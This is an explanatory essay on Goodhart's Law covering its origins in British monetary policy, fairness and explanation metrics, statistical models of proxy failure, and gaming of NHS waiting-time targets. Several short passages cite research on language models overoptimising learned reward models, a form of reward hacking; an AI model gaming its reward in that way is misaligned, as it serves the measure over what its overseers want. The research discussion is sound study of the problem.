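# Goodhart's Law in health and justice: what happens when measures of performance, fairness and explanation become targets

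## What Goodhart's Law says and where it came from

Goodhart's Law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 and included the idea in a 1975 conference paper on monetary policy. Most people now know it by the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and apply it far outside economics.

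Many applications of Goodhart's Law come from health care and criminal justice. Nobody can measure good care or equal treatment directly, so governments, courts and hospital managers count things they can see, such as hours waited, crimes recorded, or the share of each racial group that a computer model flags as high-risk. They then tie money, sanctions or reputations to these counts. The service sometimes improves as a result, but sometimes only the count does, and much of the difficulty is telling which has happened.

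### The British money equation

The original case concerned the demand for money, which is the amount of money that people and firms choose to hold, given their incomes, the price level and the interest they could earn elsewhere. If that amount follows incomes and interest rates in a regular way, a central bank can use a forecast of national income to predict the quantity of money, and can predict roughly how far that quantity will fall if it raises interest rates.

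This mattered in Britain because the International Monetary Fund came in to support sterling after the devaluation of 1967, and it derived the credit ceilings for countries in difficulty from an equation of this kind. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the idea was new to most British economists and that the Bank assigned him to find out whether the demand for money really was predictable. In *The importance of money*, Goodhart and Crockett (1970) found that the relationship looked quite stable both for narrow money, M1 (roughly cash and current accounts), and for broad money, £M3, which also includes deposits that pay interest.

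The Bank had restrained lending by direct controls more or less continuously since 1939, and its officials thought the controls were inefficient and becoming less effective. If the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, the Bank could restrain lending through interest rates alone. It acted on the finding in September 1971 by dropping the lending ceilings under a scheme called Competition and Credit Control. In the boom that followed, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though rates had reached 13 per cent by the autumn of 1973.

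In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche measured the failure. He fitted the equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict each of the next ten quarters. For broad money, the prediction was too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of those nine, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. The predictions for companies' holdings were worse still, with an error of more than 11 per cent in one quarter of 1973. Those for narrow money were much better, with only two significant errors.

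Broad money departed from its earlier pattern because the reform had ended the big banks' agreement on interest rates as well as the ceilings. The banks began to bid against each other for large deposits for the first time. They also issued certificates of deposit, which were tradable receipts for large sums left with a bank at interest. Holding money now earned more, so companies held more of it. Goodhart recalls that the bidding became strong enough to make "round-tripping" arguably profitable, with well-placed borrowers taking out loans and depositing the money at a higher rate. This raised £M3 without financing any spending.

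Hacche found some support for this account, because adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation helped explain the growth of broad money. But he acknowledged that the equation might have been faulty from the start, and many of its coefficients were statistically indistinguishable from zero in his own re-estimate. Not every link between money and the economy failed. £M3 surged and then slowed before inflation did the same, which left most British monetarists more convinced than ever that broad money was the figure to watch.

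The Bank changed the rules because it trusted a regularity that had depended on the old rules. Nobody involved tried to fake a statistic.

### Goodhart's sentence

In 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart presented a paper in which he tried to draw wider lessons from Britain's unhappy experience with the new system. He reprinted it in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). Its best-remembered remark is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

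Goodhart was thinking of most developed countries, not only Britain. Their relationships between money and income had gone wrong between 1972 and 1974, which was not surprising given an oil shock, high inflation and a property crash. But he was struck that the worst breakdown nearly always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central banking blog, he describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. That modesty seems right. Central banks had tended to choose the definition with the steadiest record so far, and such a record owes something to luck, so some deterioration was to be expected even without any pressure on the measure. By 1997 he remembered the claim as stronger than it had been, and the version in his memoir says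 that the regularity collapses, leaving out "tend to".

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and weddings predict births a year or so later. These correlations are real, but if a government that wants fewer births restricts ring sales, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation between ring sales and births will vanish. This happens without anyone cheating, because the policy changes the conditions under which the correlation held.

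Robert Lucas, an American economist, published a similar but more systematic argument in 1976. According to the Lucas critique, relationships estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict what will happen under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy in force. Steele considers Goodhart's Law the more pessimistic idea, since Lucas offered a way to make forecasts possible again by building people's likely reactions into the model. Goodhart claims that his own version is broader. He points out that an authority that has announced a target wants to be seen to meet it, so it may change its own conduct or knowingly ignore manipulation by the people it regulates.

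### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to test whether social programmes work, reached a similar conclusion from quite different material. In 1976 he wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

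One of Campbell's cases shows why the addition matters. An experimental scheme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, at a rate that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The scores therefore stopped indicating what the children knew, and the children lost teaching time that could have gone to reading or arithmetic. Campbell still thought achievement tests might be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

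A target can also distort the work being measured while the recorded figures remain accurate. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. Staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as creaming. Every recorded placement was real, so an auditor checking the count against the files would have found no error.

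Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he offered one rough comparison of how pressure affects records. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the vote count, while almost nothing had depended on the census until recently.

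Who came first depends on what counts as stating the law. Goodhart's Sydney paper is a year older than Campbell's best-known text, but Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell probably has the better claim, because versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), that Campbell arguably has precedence. Jerome Ravetz came close to the same idea in a 1971 book, which described how skilled people serve their own ends when a task's goals are too subtle to define precisely. The difference in content seems more important than the dates. Campbell's law covers harm to the work itself, which is usually the harm people care about in a hospital or a police force, whereas Goodhart's concerns a relationship between numbers.

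### The slogan, and an objection to it

The sentence that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), rather than from either man. In *'Improving ratings'*, an essay on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Keith Hoskin, writing in 1996 on the history of accountability, had already given Goodhart's Law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He thought this inevitably followed from holding people to account by numbers.

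Strathern's slogan is much stronger than Goodhart's original. Goodhart was writing about a regularity, a relation between two quantities such as broad money and national income, while Strathern's sentence is about any single measure. The slogan also drops his "tend to", so it covers every target. Goodhart does not seem to mind, and credits Strathern with restating the same concept. However, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the 1975 wording when it applies the law to computer predictions whose inputs people can manipulate.

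In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies offers two counterexamples to the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. A vaccination campaign that aims to reduce smallpox cases does not make the number of cases a bad measure of smallpox. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have been against targets as such. Davies reads the law as applying only to stand-ins, quantities that managers target because they cannot observe what they want. He advises targeting the thing you care about, and he thinks the "teaching to the test" that people deplore is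 a failure to test the right thing.

Davies is right as a matter of logic, because the slogan is a universal claim and one sound counterexample refutes it. His own boundary is harder to defend. A reader replied under the later post that we can count only the smallpox cases that somebody detected and reported, and that an official could lower the number by testing less or by frightening those who report. Even the thermostat is safe only while nobody has a motive to interfere, since an office worker who wants more heat can hang a wet cloth over the sensor. Davies accepts that a direct measure may be inaccurate but treats that as a separate problem from Goodhart's Law. In health and justice the two problems usually occur together, because the nurse, officer or clerk who makes the record often works for the organisation that it will be used to judge. The same reader suggested that a central bank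 can answer for inflation but should not compile the inflation figures.

### Goal, measure, target, proxy, gaming

A mother wants her son to become a good pianist. That is her *goal*, and she cannot observe it directly, at least not from week to week. She can observe his time at the piano, so she uses it as a *proxy* for his progress, an observable quantity that stands in for one she cannot observe directly. The total time her son writes down is the *measure*, or metric, a number meant to show how far he is meeting the goal.

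So far the sheet may be informative, since children who practise more generally play better. Then the mother promises pocket money for every week with 200 minutes on it. The measure is now a *target*, because it has a reward attached. A penalty would have the same effect, and so would a computer procedure that searches for whatever raises the number. Her son may practise more and improve, and the target will have worked. Or he may play the same easy tune for half an hour a day, or write down minutes when he didn't practise. Both are *gaming*, which means improving the measure by actions that do not serve the goal. The mother could catch the false minutes by listening at the door, but the easy tune is a harder problem because he really does play for the minutes he records.

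Fairness can go through the same steps. The goal is equal treatment, and researchers and regulators have devised numbers to stand for it. Such a number becomes a target once a law, a contract or a training procedure requires it to have a particular value.

### Measures of fairness and of explanation

Suppose a hospital uses a predictive model to choose patients for a follow-up programme. The model learns from past records to predict a *label*, the recorded outcome, here readmission within a year. It flags patients whose predicted risk is high. The invented figures below cover 100 patients in each of two groups.

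| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later readmitted | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, not readmitted | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, later readmitted | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, not readmitted | 40 | 64 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. It is 50 per cent in group A and 32 per cent in group B.

*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of outcomes. The model flags 50 of the 100 patients in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B, so it does not satisfy demographic parity.

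*Equalised odds* requires the model to treat people with the same outcome alike, so two rates must match across the groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, which is 80 per cent in group A (40 out of 50) and 50 per cent in group B (16 out of 32). The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, which is 20 per cent in group A (10 out of 50) and about 6 per cent in group B (4 out of 68). Neither rate matches. Patients in group B who will return to hospital are much less likely to get the follow-up than those in group A.

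*Calibration* requires a given risk score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. This model has only two scores, flagged and not flagged, and is perfectly calibrated. Among flagged patients, 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B are readmitted, which is 80 per cent in each group. Among the rest, 10 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 80 in group B are readmitted, which is 20 per cent in each.

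The same predictions therefore pass one test of fairness and fail two others. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibration and equalised odds cannot both hold, whatever the exact numbers. Mathematicians proved this during a dispute over risk scores in American courts.

A hospital ordered to achieve demographic parity could do so quickly by flagging a random 30 of the 80 unflagged patients in group B. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 50 per cent. But only about 6 of the 30 would be people who were going to be readmitted, because the readmission rate among unflagged patients is 20 per cent. The readmission rate among group B's flagged patients would drop from 80 to 44 per cent, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 6 to about 41 per cent. Those six patients would benefit, but the model would be no better at predicting readmission in group B.

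To test police searches for bias, researchers compare the *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons, across groups. If officers find something in 30 of every 100 searches of white drivers but only 20 of every 100 searches of Black drivers, researchers usually infer that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence. The hit rate is like the 80 per cent figure for flagged patients, with searches in place of flags and contraband in place of readmissions. However, the hospital eventually learns what happened to the patients it did not flag, whereas nobody learns what unsearched drivers had in their cars. The true positive rate therefore cannot be calculated, and even the hit rate depends on records that the police keep.

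A measure of explanation quality is a score for how well an explanation of a model's output serves its purpose. The score is often based on *faithfulness*, the degree to which the explanation reflects what drove the output. Researchers may get the score by experiment, for instance by deleting the inputs identified as important in the explanation and recording how much the prediction changes, or they may ask people to rate the explanations.

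## Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

Goodhart did not propose a mechanism in 1975, and the early cases involve more than one. Keeping the test questions secret would have helped in Texarkana, but no similar precaution would have kept the Bank of England's money equation accurate, because the Bank's own reform disrupted it.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who wants to maximize a goal G but can observe only a measure M, so the regulator sets a threshold for M and accepts whatever scores above it. In their terms, a Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of selection makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

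### The four variants

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score, because almost every measure contains some error. A health ministry that picks the hospitals with the lowest death rates this year will get some lucky hospitals along with the good ones. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental of the four and write that "it cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure.

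In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Shorter stays may go with efficient care in most hospitals, while the hospitals with the shortest stays may be sending people home too ill to leave. Sometimes the rule was always too simple, like a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the process changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so measured speed stops tracking storm damage.

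The *causal* variant arises when the regulator intervenes in the world, rather than selecting from what already exists, and the intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose that well-staffed wards tend both to complete their paperwork and to have few infections. If a manager orders every ward to complete its paperwork, the paperwork will get done but infections will not fall. This variant can arise even when the regulator has understood the situation correctly. A builder with an accurate map of wind speeds may still find that a dense cluster of windmills slows the wind. The British money equation seems to be another example.

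*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "causal" more broadly, to cover selection as well as intervention. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a computer model trained to rate answers may learn to reward length. Someone who then picks the highest-rated answers will get longer ones that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this mistake as regressional or extremal, because the person choosing has not intervened.

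The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own aims. For example, a police officer whose promotion depends on fewer burglaries may record a break-in as criminal damage. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a measure the regulator was going to use anyway from people whose motive the regulator created by attaching a reward. They call the second situation a cobra effect, after the "supposed" story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

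These categories overlap. Someone may have deliberately caused what looks like an impersonal failure of one of the first three kinds, because anyone who wants to beat a measure has to exploit its errors, push it outside its usual range or interfere with what causes it. Manheim made a similar point in reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique that called the adversarial category too broad. He argued that failures involving several parties are always, at root, single-party failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

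### Selecting the top one per cent

To illustrate the regressional variant, suppose a ministry scores a very large number of hospitals. Each hospital's score is M = G + e, where G is its true quality and e is the error in the score. Both G and e follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are also independent, so knowing a hospital's quality doesn't help predict its error.

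The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The covariance of M with G is 1, because only the G part of M varies with G. The correlation is therefore 1 ÷ (1.41 × 1), or about 0.71.

The ministry picks the top 1 per cent by score. On a standard normal curve, the top 1 per cent lies above 2.326, so the cutoff for M is 2.326 × 1.41, or about 3.29. The average of a standard normal variable above a cutoff equals the curve's height there divided by the share above it, here 0.02665 ÷ 0.01, or 2.665. Multiplying by 1.41 gives an average score of about 3.8 for the chosen hospitals.

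The chosen hospitals' average quality is about 1.9, which is half their average score, and the other half is luck. G and e have the same distribution and contribute equally to M, so the best guess of G for a hospital with any given score is M ÷ 2.

Within the chosen group, the correlation between M and G is 0.30. When a standard normal quantity is restricted to values above a bar z, and those values average a, its variance is 1 + za − a², which here is 0.097. M has twice the variance of a standard normal, so its variance within the group is 0.194, down from 2. Hospitals with identical scores still differ in quality, with a variance of 0.5, so the variance of G within the group is 0.194 ÷ 4 + 0.5, or 0.548. The covariance of G and M within the group is 0.194 ÷ 2, or 0.097. Dividing this covariance by √(0.194 × 0.548) gives the correlation.

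The same steps give the figures for other bars.

| Hospitals chosen | Average score M | Average quality G | Correlation of M with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

Stricter selection still finds better hospitals, but the ministry would be wrong to treat their scores as accurate measures of quality. If it measured the top 1 per cent again the next year, their average score would drop from 3.8 to 1.9 even if their quality hadn't changed, because the good luck that raised their first scores would not carry over. Someone would probably mistake the drop for complacency caused by the award.

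The best guess of a hospital's quality is half its score at every level, both before and after selection. The correlation falls only because the chosen hospitals have similar scores, so the score explains little of the difference in quality between them. Statisticians call this range restriction. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's Law, partly because the measure was imperfect before selection and is no worse at the top. That seems right about Goodhart's 1975 wording, and it creates a difficulty for Manheim and Garrabrant, because the relationship between M and G does not collapse in their own simplest model.

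### How the tails of the error change the result

All of this assumed that errors follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the formula M = G + e and the assumption of independence, but varied the shape of the error distribution. They proved that when selection is very strong, the outcome depends on the distribution's *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

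The table shows why by comparing two hospitals, one with a true quality of 1 and the other with a true quality of 0. It lists how many times more likely the better hospital is to clear the bar. The exponential errors average 1. The power-law errors exceed x with probability 1 ÷ x^2.5, for x above 1.

| Bar for M | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
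| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If errors are normally distributed, raising the bar increasingly favours the better hospital, because the worse hospital needs an extra point of error to clear it, and that extra point becomes almost impossible to get.

With exponential errors, raising the bar doesn't change the comparison. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the case where G is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Once the bar is high enough, the average quality of the chosen group stops rising, and the correlation of M with G within the group is exactly zero. They call this a *weak* Goodhart's law because selecting harder brings no benefit but does no harm.

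Power-law errors have a thick tail, so raising the bar shrinks the better hospital's advantage. At a bar of 100, it would be only about 1.03 times as likely to get over. A hospital that scores that high does so through an enormous error, so a point of real quality hardly matters. When G lies between 0 and 1, the average quality of the chosen group rises at first as the bar goes up, then falls back to the average for all hospitals, which is what the ministry would get by choosing at random.

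Along the way, the correlation between score and quality among the hospitals that clear the bar turns negative, so a higher score is a sign of lower quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *strong* Goodhart's law. Worse hospitals need larger errors to clear the bar, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot in proportion to their size. In the table's example, the worse hospital scores 16.7 on average when it clears a bar of 10, while the better one scores 16.

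As long as the errors are independent of quality, though, the chosen group is never worse on average than a random draw, because a better hospital is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Stricter selection can do harm here only in the sense that it loses the improvement milder selection had gained.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also considered a goal with a power-law tail, as when a few hospitals are far better than the rest. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, extreme scores come mostly from extreme quality, and the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers approaches 1. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation turns negative as before. The first result contradicts Manheim and Garrabrant's statement that an inexact measure necessarily diverges from the goal in the tail, at least if divergence means a weaker correlation.

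Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions, also assuming that the error is independent of the goal. They showed what happens to the average goal among the chosen as the bar goes up. If the error has a thick tail and the goal a sufficiently thinner one, that average returns to the average for everybody. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, it rises without limit. They were interested in training language models against a learned score, and the scores from the two scoring models they tested looked consistent with thin tails.

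El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the thick-tailed cases. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which would be high for a hospital measure, the ministry would run this risk if it chose fewer than about half of the hospitals. With a correlation of 0.99, it could choose as few as the top 14 per cent, and choosing only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

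These numbers are too pessimistic for general use because they depend on errors with a thick tail and a goal with a limited range. In one numerical example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail as well. The rule would have put the danger point at 1 in 256, but it was actually around 1 in 4 million.

### When quality and error are related

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false. A badly run hospital may keep worse records than a good one, or have more to hide. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have thicker tails where quality is lower. They prove that selecting for ever higher scores then lowers the average quality of the chosen group without limit, leaving it far worse than a group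 chosen at random.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and sorts outcomes by how the goal changes as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | What happens to the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
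| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The ministry's example with normal errors is benign. The labels have changed since 2024. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called a bounded goal with independent power-law errors "strong" because the correlation turned negative. Under the 2025 definitions, it is only weak, because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum. The new definitions are more useful, since a ministry cares about the quality of the hospitals it chooses rather than a correlation among them.

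Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse two kinds of dependence between goal and error. In the first, the two are jointly normal. The goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. The average goal among those above a high bar m is then approximately m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c). In the ministry's example, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the average goal is about half the bar. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome stays benign whatever the covariance if the goal varies more than the error.

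That proviso guarantees that a + c is positive, which means that the measure and the goal were positively correlated to begin with. Suppose instead that errors vary more than quality and that bad hospitals get most of the errors that raise scores, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. Then a + c is negative, so the measure was misleading before anyone made it a target, and every rise in the bar selects worse hospitals even though no distribution has a thick tail.

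The other case also has thick-tailed errors, but hospitals with lower quality tend to have larger errors. Quality, the goal, has a minimum of zero. As the bar rises, the average quality of the chosen hospitals falls towards zero, which makes this a strong Goodhart's law under the new definition. The decline is faster when the error has a thinner tail. If b now stands for the exponent of the power law, each doubling of an already high bar divides average quality by four when b is 3 and by eight when b is 4. A very large error is rarer under the thinner tail, so it is stronger evidence that the hospital is one of the worst. When errors were independent of quality, a thinner tail made the problem milder. A link between error and quality can therefore reverse the effect of a thinner tail, though one constructed example can't establish how often this happens.

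El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a less abstract example, in which they simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user who grows attached to whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated how quickly the user becomes attached. Although the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest goal score of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

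*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to harm the goal, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. Hospitals face the same difficulty, because extreme errors are rare in ordinary data and spotting one requires separate knowledge of the goal. The paper also suggests that strong failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, but the theorems do not establish that. They show what follows if the error has a given shape, and hardly anybody has made the measurements needed to find out which shapes are common.

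### Paying for one task out of two

So far, the ministry has chosen among hospitals whose behaviour stayed fixed. Once pay depends on the measure, people change what they do, and then even a measure with no error can do damage. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built the standard model of this. Their 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

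In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. For example, a clinic doctor sees patients (measured) and explains their treatment to them (unmeasured). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of the measured task. The doctor puts more effort into seeing patients until the added tiredness or lost time outweighs the added bonus. Explaining treatment earns no bonus, so the doctor does it only as long as it is no burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly put in some effort without a bonus, so the employer has some effort on the unmeasured task to lose.

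If the two tasks compete for the same time and energy, a higher bonus makes the doctor see more patients, which makes each explanation more of a burden, so the doctor explains less. Write C₁₂ for the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ for how fast the cost of explaining rises as the doctor does more of it. Each extra unit of measured work then displaces C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ units of unmeasured work. The best bonus is

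bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of each task is worth to the employer. The top line is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bottom line reduces the bonus further if the measure is noisy (σ²) and the doctor dislikes an unpredictable income (r). C₁₁ is how fast the cost of measured work rises.

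Suppose an extra hour of seeing patients is worth £100 but displaces half an hour of explanation worth £80. The net gain is £20, so the best bonus is £20 an hour, even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the doctor does not mind risk. An employer who looked only at the measured task would pay £100. If the lost half hour of explanation were worth more than £100, the best bonus would be negative.

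The tasks can also help each other. If seeing more patients makes explaining easier for a doctor, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should exceed £100. Whether a target does harm therefore depends partly on whether the measured and unmeasured parts of a job compete, and an employer cannot learn this by studying the measure alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a builder who is renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's care and courtesy. The builder does not mind how to divide the day between the two, but without any care the job is worthless to the owner. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into speed. So the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This result depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes for the builder.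 If they are not, a small bonus may still be worthwhile.

They draw their evidence from companies. American fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales but typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive pay, although the restaurants were much alike. They argue that a franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because he or she owns it, while a manager on a strong sales bonus would neglect it. The pattern fits the model but does not test it, since the two groups differ in other ways.

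One of their remedies is to split the work, giving one person the measurable tasks with a strong bonus and another person the rest with pay that depends less on performance. They admit that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks. For example, a surgeon cannot hand the careful part of an operation to a colleague.

Campbell's employment office is the multitask problem in miniature, since placing easy applicants and helping difficult ones competed for the same hours.

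### What the models leave out about institutions

The tail theorems assume that the distribution of errors is fixed before anyone selects. But the errors in a hospital's score come partly from people who know about the selection. If the lowest-scoring hospitals are threatened with closure, their managers have the strongest reason to misreport. The threat could therefore create the link between poor quality and score-inflating errors that makes selection dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that they leave out adversaries. Other researchers have modelled people who adapt to a published scoring rule, but they usually assume that there is a single decision-maker and that it is known how hard it is to change one's score.

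Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker might waste effort on manipulating the measure, and that the employer would then weaken the bonus to limit the waste. But they assume an employer who wants the goal itself and knows what each task is worth. A government minister may care most about announcing that a target has been met, as Goodhart observed of authorities in general. There is also seldom just one employer. A ministry sets a target for a hospital board, the board presses its managers, and the managers press the nurses, who may never see a bonus but may fear for their jobs.

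Public targets also tend to have a cut-off, while the bonus in the model rises steadily with each unit of work. Under a four-hour limit on waiting, a hospital gains nothing by cutting a patient's wait from three hours to two, but gains a lot by cutting it from just over four hours to just under. The model also keeps the doctor's motives fixed, including the willingness to do a set amount of unrewarded work. A real doctor may resist a target out of professional pride, or may gradually come to see work the hospital doesn't count as somebody else's job.

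The largest simplification is treating the goal, G, as a single number on which everybody agrees. A hospital's average quality can rise while care for one group of patients gets worse, and an average can't show whether groups are treated equally. In the criminal courts, people disagree about the goal as well as how to measure it. A judge who wants fewer people in jail before trial and fewer crimes by people on bail has no G to maximise until someone decides how to weigh one against the other.

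## Waiting-time targets in English and New Zealand hospitals

By 2000, patients of Britain's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) had faced long waits for about forty years. In England, the government responded by setting a few time limits, with penalties for missing them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar services without the penalties, which makes the effects of England's policy unusually easy to judge.

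### The star ratings

An NHS trust is a public body that runs hospitals, an ambulance service or local care. From 2001 to July 2005, the Department of Health published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each trust in England (Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, 2006). The rating drew on about 50 kinds of target but depended most on a few key ones.

Several of the targets concerned waiting times. Ambulance crews had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to deal with a growing share of their patients within four hours. For planned ("elective") hospital admissions, the longest permitted wait was 12 months at the end of March 2003 and nine months a year later.

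Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning. Trusts' ratings were public, and managers of trusts with poor ratings were more likely to be sacked. Trusts that did well faced less inspection.

The reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, even though more patients were coming. The ambulance figures are more telling, because the eight-minute target stayed the same while the consequences for managers who missed it changed. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts met it for only 40 per cent of calls. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust met it for nearly 70 per cent.

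Bevan and Hood also compare England with the other UK countries. At the end of March 2003, English trusts reported virtually nobody waiting more than 12 months for elective admission. In Scotland, 10 per cent of patients on the list had waited that long, as had 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, and reported waits in those countries had not generally improved since 2000. The difference is good evidence that the English regime changed something, although the English figures came from trusts whose managers could lose their jobs if the reported waits were too long.

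### Ambulances at eight minutes

If ambulance crews drive as fast as they can, the number of calls they reach in each successive minute should peak and then fall gradually. In some English trusts, the number jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just afterwards. The Commission for Health Improvement found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit.

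Trusts could also influence the figure without altering any recorded times. They started the clock at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. There were strong allegations that some had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. This would have improved response times while keeping the records accurate, but people in rural areas would have waited longer.

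Some emergency departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free for other calls. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Another target required emergency patients to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

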